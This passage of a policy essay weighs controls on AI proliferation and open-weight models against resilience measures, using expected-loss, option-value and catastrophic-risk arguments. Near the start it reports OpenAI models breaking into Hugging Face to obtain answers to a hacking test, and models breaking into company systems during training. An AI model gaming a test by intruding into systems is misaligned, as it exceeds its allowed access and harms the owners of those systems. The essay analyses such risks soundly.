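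Hugging Face does not report how much time it lost to the refusals or whether the intruder did more damage because of them. It also had the staff and hardware to switch models during an emergency, which a school or a small hospital would probably lack. One incident is not enough to tell whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

When Hugging Face published its account of the attack, it did not know which model was responsible. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's models, which had been trying to get the answers to a hacking test. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the two companies were investigating together. The attack involved no published or stolen weights, so even perfect controls on the spread of AI capabilities would not have prevented it.

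### The general argument against non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on several of these side effects to argue against "nonproliferation", by which they mean policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences to build models and bans on open weights. They think such policies would be hard to enforce and would leave society more exposed when they failed.

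The knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread, and the cost of training them keeps falling. Criminals can ignore licensing rules. A government that wanted to stop a given capability from spreading would have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres, so its measures would become more intrusive while becoming less effective. If one employee leaked the weights, or someone found a much cheaper way to train, the main defence would be gone. Officials who had relied on it might have neglected other protections.

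Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that with fewer models, more products would share the same weakness, as when worms spread among Windows computers in the 2000s. This part of the argument is less convincing, because Tse and colleagues describe the same problem when many products are built on a few open models. The problem seems to depend on how many good models there are rather than on whether their weights are public.

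They would instead place the main defences where an attack meets its target. Even when a host cannot recognise a scammer's request, a mail filter can look for suspicious patterns across many messages, and a browser can block the fake website an email links to.

Howard proposed a similar policy two years earlier. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI, such as in medicine, instead of the development of models. He argued that the more powerful AI becomes, the more dangerous it is for a few organisations to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case, by contrast, depends on AI remaining a tool that people can control, and they concede that promoting open models could make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

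Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence against this, as is an August report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, that OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted their models broke into other companies' systems during training. Howard could call a training run a kind of use, but rules for medicine and other high-risk applications would not have covered such a run.

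*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, compares AI with encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and investigated a programmer for releasing his code. Courts and later officials undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The precedent shows that a government can misjudge a technology with many good uses. The comparison is imperfect, though, because encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws is as useful for exploiting them as for fixing them.

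They accept that limits on access might help in the short run, and they think that tests before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. They object mainly to controls that governments would have to maintain and tighten for years.

### Using the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, takes the danger more seriously but also rejects permanent controls. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to release a new pathogen or attack a power grid, and that a single successful attack might be catastrophic. But she distinguishes restricting the most advanced models at any given time from restricting a fixed ability. A government can track the enormous clusters of chips that the most advanced models need, but a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox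 at home, becomes cheaper to reproduce until a model that has it can run on a gaming computer.

She uses uranium to illustrate the problem. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Her strategy is for governments and companies to use this time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. They can lengthen it by delaying a model's spread for a limited time or by predicting dangerous abilities earlier. The value of controls on spread therefore depends on what people do with the delay.

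A well-equipped attacker might have to wait only four to seven months, judging by recent evidence from hacking. An organised security team can install updates in that time, but replacing a hospital's obsolete equipment, or passing and enforcing a law on DNA suppliers, usually takes much longer. Defenders would have to start much of this work before the dangerous model existed, which is why Toner emphasises forecasting so heavily.

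### What resilience covers

Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. One of the most concrete ways to build it is DNA-synthesis screening. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. Suppliers that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. An attacker who got a recipe from an AI model would still have to get the order past the supplier. Screening fails if the attacker finds a careless supplier or owns a machine that prints DNA. Howard concedes that securing all such machines would be a big job, but thinks it would be much smaller than policing the world's computers.

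For software, the equivalent measures are finding and patching flaws. Bug bounties encourage this by paying people who report flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan want bounties to cover more than technology companies' products, and want AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. The Firefox attacks showed that patching protects only those who install the fix in time.

The table lists measures that Narayanan, Kapoor and Toner propose or praise.

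| Measure | What people do | Harm it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-synthesis screening | Suppliers refuse dangerous orders | Engineered pandemics |
| Disease monitoring, vaccines, stocks of masks | Health authorities detect and contain outbreaks sooner | Pandemics of any origin |
| Patching and bug bounties | Developers fix flaws and users install the fixes | Hacking and data theft |
| Mail filters and browser warnings | Providers block suspicious messages and sites | Phishing and related fraud |
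| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Staff and users report failures | Many kinds, but only after the harm has begun |

Most of these measures work whichever tool the attacker used. This is a considerable advantage over controls on spread, which fail whenever the attacker can find a substitute. In the invented example earlier, controls prevented 150 of 1,000 cases of misuse. If those cases were phishing attacks, a mail filter that stopped one in five would prevent 200, including attacks that used hosted models, old models or human writers.

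Resilience also has gaps. Nothing in the table would stop a teenager from making a fake nude of a classmate, and only the last row could help much with a biased hiring tool. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI remains a normal technology, discrimination, job losses and inequality matter far more than catastrophe, and they want to protect labour markets and the free press. But it is much less clear which measures would achieve these goals than which would protect people from phishing.

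Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge a practical objection to the resilience they recommend. It needs money from legislatures and work by many agencies, companies and hospitals, whereas a president can restrict a few AI developers with one order. They think this helps explain why governments have invested so little in resilience. Anyone choosing a policy should therefore compare restrictions with the defences governments are likely to build, which may be much weaker than those Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

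### Attacks that outrun defence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does not change the answer to bioterrorism, because existing measures, such as limits on dangerous materials, will also work against terrorists who use AI. This overlooks the number of attempts. If defences stop each attempt independently with probability s, and there are n attempts, then:

chance that at least one attack succeeds = 1 − sⁿ

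Suppose, with invented numbers, that defences stop 99% of attempts to start a pandemic. With 10 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI enables many more people to try and there are 100 attempts, the chance rises to about 63%, even though the defences are as good as before. Either controls that cut the number of attempts back to 10 or defences that stopped 99.9% of the 100 attempts would return the risk to about 10%.

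The same reasoning matters less for fraud. If filters stop 99% of fraudulent emails, roughly 99% of the potential victims keep their money, and the fraud that gets through does not spread to everyone else. Resilience could replace controls more easily for everyday misuse than for a pandemic. This weakens the claim that controls would also reduce most other AI harms, because other measures work best against those harms.

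Toner admits that her strategy could fail if several new threats arrive within a few years or the necessary changes prove too slow. It could also fail if somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, because defenders would then have no buffer. She still expects better results from using whatever time there is than from trying to restrict access indefinitely. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to limits on what developers build and release. The paper notes that such limits impede beneficial uses too and become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

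### From the NTIA report to current US policy

President Biden asked the Commerce Department to consider the risks and benefits of published weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration received 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. The agency considered marginal risk and looked mainly at models with at least tens of billions of weights, which left out many of the smaller models people can run at home.

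NTIA's list of the benefits of open weights included more participants in AI research, less control of the market by a few large developers, and better protection of data. Its list of risks included threats to national security, privacy, safety and civil rights, made worse by the developer's loss of control over the weights. NTIA concluded that there wasn't enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, including on how far open models trailed closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if the risks grew.

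NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had built or released the dangerous model. That could be too late for open weights.

Current US policy favours open-weight models over the strongest hosted models. On 4 August 2026 the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. The review is voluntary and exempts open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the exemption is for models by American companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. According to Xinhua, the review is for closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities.

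Later that month the White House published a national security strategy for science and technology. It lists 15 critical areas, including AI, but does not mention open weights, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). A separate AI plan was still due. By mid-October the government had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on its trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases, alongside efforts to strengthen American open models.

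For anyone worried about irreversible spread, the August exemption covers the wrong models. The government reviews hosted models, which their owners can still withdraw, but exempts open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The exemption makes some sense while open models trail closed ones, because officials will usually have seen a new ability in a hosted model first. But testing a hosted model does not show how easily someone could strip the safeguards from an open one. Xinhua reports that open-weight models may face review later if their abilities jump, but by then the weights could already be public.

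## Why do many advocates make catastrophic risk the main reason?

Many advocates support controls on the spread of AI capabilities, despite the drawbacks, mainly because they want to prevent a catastrophe. They argue that the harm would be enormous and permanent, that governments have done little to prevent it, and that there may be no second chance to do so.

### The steps of the argument

The argument starts with the scale of the possible harm. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next 100 years: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.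 On these figures, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The second step in the argument is irreversibility. When researchers found the bias in the hospital software, the manufacturer could work on a fairer version. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) describes ruin as an absorbing barrier, a point from which nobody recovers. Publishing a dangerous model would also be irreversible, and it would come before any such ruin.

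The third reason is neglect. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, but they rely on an estimate for 2020, which is very likely out of date. Neglect matters because the first measures usually do the most good. In their illustration, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak and remove half a percentage point of risk. Early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, which would also remove half a point on its own, but only a quarter of a point if research is already safer. Neglect alone doesn't justify putting catastrophic risk first, though, because work against biased hiring tools may be underfunded too.

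Finally, people often learn about safety from accidents, and after extinction nobody would be left to learn. This argument applies fully only to existential catastrophes. After a catastrophe such as a pandemic that killed 20 million people, governments could still tighten their rules before the next one. An advocate who fears pandemics and one who fears extinction may therefore both put catastrophe first, for somewhat different reasons.

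### Current estimates of the risk

In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher, then said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

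*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports other estimates from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build superintelligence, collects estimates stated by prominent figures. More recent estimates appear in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* and Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

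| Who | Estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher, 2023 | 20% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction |
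| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction, with no period stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI, 2026 | 70% (reported) | Extinction within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Averaging these figures would be misleading because they describe different events, periods and conditions. They also depend on who answers. When organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey, the mean answer was 50.5% before the event began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection, since people worried about AI are more likely to attend. They are probably also more likely to take jobs in AI safety. But concern extends beyond a few specialists. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic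 risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Advocates usually combine probability and scale in an expected loss:

expected loss = chance of the event × number of deaths × value of preventing one death

Regulators derive the last term from what people will pay for small improvements in their own safety, so it does not put a price on any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

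Suppose an event would kill all 340 million Americans, and a policy cuts the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points. The policy saves 0.001 × 340 million = 340,000 lives in expectation, about as many as die on American roads in eight years. At $10 million a life, it is worth $3.4 trillion. This calculation includes only people alive now.

Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious calculation for a ten-year programme costing under $400 billion. They assume it cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so they multiply by 5/9 and get about 181,500 American lives saved in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume the government pays at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later,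 and they discount the benefit by 7% a year. It is still $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

Most of that money would be spent on dangers other than AI, through vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, and measures against nuclear war. AI safety and governance would receive up to $10 billion. The calculation therefore supports preventing catastrophes in general, and anyone using it to argue for controls on AI models would have to show separately how much those controls would reduce the risk.

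The 0.1-point reduction in risk is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. With their other cautious inputs, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, or 0.08 if only people alive today count. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure and more ordinary values for a life and the discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

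Shulman and Thornley offer this argument as an alternative to longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to how the distant future goes. Many longtermists hold that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on that view would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting medical care to fund refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this. In a survey they cite, only 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, though the share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences.

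### Jones's estimates

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. During the pandemic, Americans lost about 4% of GDP while limiting a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%, and Jones notes that many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. A person who values their life at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

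Willingness to pay is only half the problem, because the money also has to reduce the risk. In Jones's model, the risk comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and people decide how much to spend on reducing it before then. If s is the share of income they spend, the best choice satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Jones suggests at least 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V. Their product is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 1.8% of its income.

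His full model gives larger numbers. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction. Money could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The table shows the best annual spending when one input changes.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can eliminate only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
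| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from ranges, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, or about $2.3 trillion a year for the United States, again with no value placed on future generations. It was zero in 33% of the runs. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where it was zero fell to 13%. In the published version, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered.

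The zeros come from low risks and ineffective measures. By Jones's approximation, people should spend nothing if:

fraction of avoidable risk that a year's GDP removes × years of spending × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of GDP. The baseline calculation is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero, even though a 1% risk of extinction would remain. Likewise, the size of the possible loss would not by itself justify controls on the spread of AI capabilities if nobody used the delay.

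Jones does give a reason to worry about spread in particular. In slides about the paper, he observes that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare. He contrasts them with a future chatbot that helps someone design an extremely lethal virus whose symptoms take three weeks to appear.

### The value of waiting

Even people who doubt these estimates may prefer to wait before doing something they cannot undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between developing natural land and preserving it. People who preserve the land can still develop it later, but those who build on it may be unable to restore it. If they expect to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, which economists call option value. Arrow and Fisher found that someone who compares only the average benefits will take the irreversible step too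 readily, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

The same reasoning applies to publishing a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth 10, and a 10% chance of causing losses of 60. Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 on average, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose the developer could first test the model for a year, and the delay would reduce the benefits from 10 to 9. If the tests reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer publishes it only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 on average.

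Waiting can be worthwhile even if the tests are imperfect. If they caught a dangerous model only half the time, waiting would still be worth 8.1 − 0.05 × 60 = 5.1. In this example, the tests would need to catch a dangerous model only a little over 15% of the time to justify waiting.

Waiting has no option value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. After a year without useful tests, publishing would be worth 2.1, less than the 3 from publishing at the start. The option value also shrinks if another developer publishes a comparable model during the year, because the losses would then occur whatever the first developer did. Open models follow closely behind hosted ones, so one developer acting alone might have much less than a year to learn.

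Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If waiting a year permanently reduced the benefits from 10 to 3, it would be worth only 2.7. For example, if a developer withholds a model that would have led to a cure, people who die of the disease in the meantime cannot benefit from the model's later release. Jones (2025) considers this problem in a later set of slides, calculating what one-time risk of killing everyone people would accept in return for AI that greatly speeds up economic growth. With one common assumption about how much people value extra income, they would accept a 33% risk. If they are more risk-averse, they would accept 2% or less, since people who are already rich gain little from consuming more. But if AI also halved death rates, even quite risk-averse people would accept about 25%.

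That last figure depends on treating death from cancer and death from AI as equivalent, which they may be for somebody thinking only of their own survival. But most people also care whether their children and their society outlive them. Controls on spread would also delay fewer medical benefits than a halt to AI development, because a drug company could still use a hosted model. However, these controls could cause a different irreversible loss if a year of exclusive access let one company or government entrench its power.

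Economists have also applied the idea to technology as a whole. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that society "may need the option to buy time". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, because those tools do not yet exist. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, this would create an option that is currently missing. The signatories did not ask for an immediate pause.

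### "The probabilities are guesses"

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that figures like "over 10%" sound scientific but have no data behind them. This objection is strong because nobody can count past extinctions caused by AI, and Shulman and Thornley concede that researchers' answers in an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording. Figures also change as people repeat them. Shendruk, for example, quotes the Anthropic researcher's estimate for "the next decade" and then describes it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

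The other inputs are also uncertain. In 2004 Richard Posner, an American judge, tried to calculate whether a particle accelerator in New York was worth running, given a tiny chance that it would destroy the Earth. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion and concluded that the experiment had a net cost of $100 million. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that he valued each life at $50,000 and then doubled the total as a "crude adjustment" for future lives. Using Jones's $10 million a life would have made the $600 trillion figure 200 times larger. An analyst could probably have reached either verdict by choosing different defensible inputs.

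Advocates can reply that ignoring the risk also relies on a guess that the probability is close to zero. They also don't need an exact figure. In Jones's approximation, with his other baseline inputs, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 0.3%, so whether the true risk is 5% or 50% makes little difference to the basic decision. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.01% should reject the conclusion, but would need a good reason to be so confident when many researchers give estimates hundreds of times higher.

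Part of the argument also doesn't depend on guesses about unprecedented events. Shulman and Thornley note that pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century, an annual risk of 1%. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Measures that reduced the risk by a fifth would be worth 0.2% of that sum, or $32 billion a year, even if no worse pandemic ever came. Loss of control over AI has no comparable record, so this reasoning supports vaccines and disease monitoring much better than it supports restrictions on models. It also doesn't show what effect a given restriction would have, which is usually even harder to estimate than the danger itself.

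### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Another worry is that the method could justify almost anything. *The Precautionary Principle* treats permanent ruin as an infinite harm. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite, so no finite benefit could justify a risk of ruin. In a 2023 Noema essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. They ask why anyone who accepted this reasoning for AI would not bomb data centres.

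Treating catastrophes as infinite losses doesn't even help us choose between policies. A ban on open models might have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a permanent dictatorship, and permitting them might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to extinction. If both outcomes are infinitely bad, both policies have an infinite expected loss, so we can't use expected loss to tell which is better.

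This defeats the infinite version of the argument and casts doubt on versions that rely on vast numbers of future people. It only slightly weakens the finite version. Jones, as well as Shulman and Thornley, use probabilities around 1% and the same value of life that governments use for road safety. Under their method, the best choice can be to do nothing, as it was in a third of Jones's runs, and spending is limited to roughly what people would pay for their own safety.

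The physics debate concerns much smaller probabilities. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses whether an experiment's chance of causing a catastrophe should be far below one in a million billion per year. The paper accepts that such a limit may be too strict once the scientific benefits are considered. A 1% risk over a decade is around a trillion times larger, and people routinely buy insurance against risks of that size.

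But the finite version also has a weakness. Regulators estimate the value of a life from small payments for risks of about 1 in 10,000. Jones multiplies that value by a 1% risk and gets more than a year's income. Few people could pay that much, and nobody has observed people choosing to. His largest spending figures are therefore less well supported than his conclusion that the right amount is well above zero.

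### Implausible extinction and present suffering

Richards and colleagues also think that extinction by a superintelligent AI is extremely unlikely. They argue that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that AI cannot do these things by itself. People supply its electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive. It would stop needing them only if mining, shipping and manufacturing were fully automated, and people could intervene at each stage of that automation.

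The point about physical dependence still has force. Software has advanced faster than the essay's readers might have expected in 2023, and *Pacing the Frontier* states that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. But automating AI research is still far from automating mines. Dependence gives only limited protection, though, because a badly designed system might damage something it needs, and a terrorist who used AI to engineer a virus would not need AI to run the economy. Richards and colleagues accept that flawed or misused AI could kill millions. Their argument therefore gives much more reason to doubt extinction by a rogue AI than to doubt catastrophic misuse, the danger that controls on spread most directly address.

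*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines two 2025 publications that predict superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Both predictions require AI to rapidly improve itself, become superintelligent and have lethal goals. All three together are less likely than any one of them. If the first has a probability of 50%, the second 50% given the first, and the third 20% given both, the combined probability is 5%. This is a good objection to near-certainty, but 5% would still be more than enough for Jones's calculation.

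Richards and colleagues would put present suffering first because it is certain. An expected-value calculation gives certainty no extra weight, so saving one life for sure counts the same as a 1% chance of saving a hundred. But when a problem is certain, there is often better evidence about how to fix it. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure an 84% reduction in bias, while nobody may ever know if a restriction on a model prevents a pandemic. A government that distrusts its estimates can reasonably prefer a measure with a proven effect to one without, particularly if both draw on the same budget.

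Expected totals also don't show who suffers. A policy that saves many lives in expectation could leave the same people facing discrimination in hospitals, banks and job applications. This is a reason to fund remedies for those harms alongside work on catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the catastrophe is unlikely. Richards and colleagues answer that attention is limited, as money is, which is a separate question about how people and institutions behave.

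### Harm that accumulates

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the separation between catastrophe and everyday harm that the arguments so far assume. In what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event causes extinction or an irreversible decline, as when a superintelligent AI seizes the resources it needs for some goal. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

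Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has destroyed trust in shared sources of information, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven attack shuts down power grids on three continents, causing a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. Markets crash, people no longer believe official instructions, and governments dealing with riots at home fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

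A simple formula shows why the earlier harms could matter so much:

chance of collapse = chance of a severe shock × chance that society fails to recover from it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a severe shock has a 10% chance of happening in a decade and that a healthy society has a 1% chance of failing to recover from it. The risk of collapse is then 0.1%. If years of fraud, unemployment and distrust raise the chance of failing to recover to 5%, the risk of collapse rises to 0.5%. This increase of 0.4 percentage points is four times the reduction that Shulman and Thornley's programme has to achieve, even though no single AI system caused a disaster.

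Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the way Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, so the example also supports the objection. She also considers the objection that nobody could predict so many interacting disruptions, and replies that this is a reason to monitor them and look for early signs of danger. That is a fair answer about what to do, but it doesn't show how likely such a collapse is. She accepts that the hypothesis needs simulations and better measurements.

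Some people who emphasise decisive events also accept that other harms can contribute to existential risk. Shulman and Thornley call climate change and nuclear war existential risk factors, because they could make humanity more vulnerable to other disasters even if they did not end civilisation themselves. Mass unemployment or a breakdown of trust could be risk factors too. If so, the disagreement is mostly about how much these harms add to existential risk.

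Experts asked about a broad range of dangers don't sharply separate catastrophic risks from other harms either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current practices continued. With practical countermeasures, five risks remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. But the study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At $10 million a life, a million deaths amount to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A harm that qualifies only through its financial losses may therefore be much smaller than the catastrophes that Ord or Jones has in mind.

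If Kasirzadeh is right, whether a harm is catastrophic depends partly on what it can lead to, as well as on its size. A wave of fraud that destroys confidence in banks during a crisis could be both a social harm and a catastrophic risk. The distinction would remain, because she does not claim that every social harm threatens civilisation. A hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants is unjust whether or not it makes a society less able to survive a blackout, and advocates of fairness should not have to prove that it does.

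If the hypothesis is right, putting catastrophe first is also a weaker reason to want controls on spread. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks need centralised control, like nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulative ones need many bodies that watch different parts of society and share what they find. Controls on spread might slow the hacking in her 2040 scenario, but would do little about its unemployment or state surveillance. If access to AI stayed with a few companies and governments, the controls could worsen the centralisation of power, one of the five risks that the surveyed experts still rated above 10%.

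## Does putting catastrophe first mean restricting open-weight models?

Someone who puts preventing catastrophe first has an obvious reason to oppose publishing the weights of very capable models, since nobody can recall them. But many people with this priority don't support a ban, and at least one well-known safety researcher thinks open weights may make the worst catastrophe slightly less likely. Their position depends largely on which catastrophe they fear and what they would lose in a political fight over open models.

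### A red line at expert virologists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for limiting the release of open-weight models. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper says states should threaten sabotage to deter one another from racing towards superintelligence. They should also keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and compete in areas such as chip-making. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, it proposes an international agreement not to release the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the ability of an expert virologist. It compares publishing a dangerous model's weights to publishing a bioweapon "cookbook", which anyone could then use indefinitely.

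They base this on the balance between attack and defence. A technology that mainly helps defenders should spread widely, but one that gives attackers the means to cause a catastrophe should not. In biology they think attackers have the advantage, because a virus copies itself while scientists are still working on a cure. In computing, who has the advantage depends on the target. Browsers such as Chrome get frequent updates, but the operators of a power grid may leave flaws unpatched for years because they can't switch the machines off or because the software's developer has gone out of business. Publishing the same model could therefore be fairly safe for browsers but dangerous for power grids.

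Hendrycks and colleagues propose something milder than the licensing schemes of 2023. They doubt that licences suit a technology whose best safeguards change every year, and would instead presume a developer partly responsible if somebody used its AI to cause serious harm. That might discourage open release almost as much as a licence would, since a developer can't cut off an abuser after publishing the model. They also accept that no company can realistically keep its weights from a determined superpower, and aim only to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. They think a public release may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival state, because terrorists are much more likely than a state to make a bioweapon.

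Narrow limits on open models would do little about everyday misuse. Restricting only models with expert-level virology skills would leave most open models available, including the image generators that offenders use and the chatbots that can write a phishing email. Toh and Jain likewise want to withhold only the most capable models, so that people can still adapt the others, for example to languages that large companies neglect.

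### MIRI's shift from release to training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants much stricter limits, though it now says less about open weights. In its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), MIRI thought the models of the time probably posed no catastrophic risk. It worried about later ones because developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities, or rule out unexpected ones after training it.

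Since November 2025 MIRI has proposed that the United States and China lead an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, defines the limits by the number of calculations used in training and the number of chips in one place.

| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^22 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
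| Further training of a finished model with more than 10^23 | Prohibited |
| Any training with more than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | The chips must move to a monitored facility |

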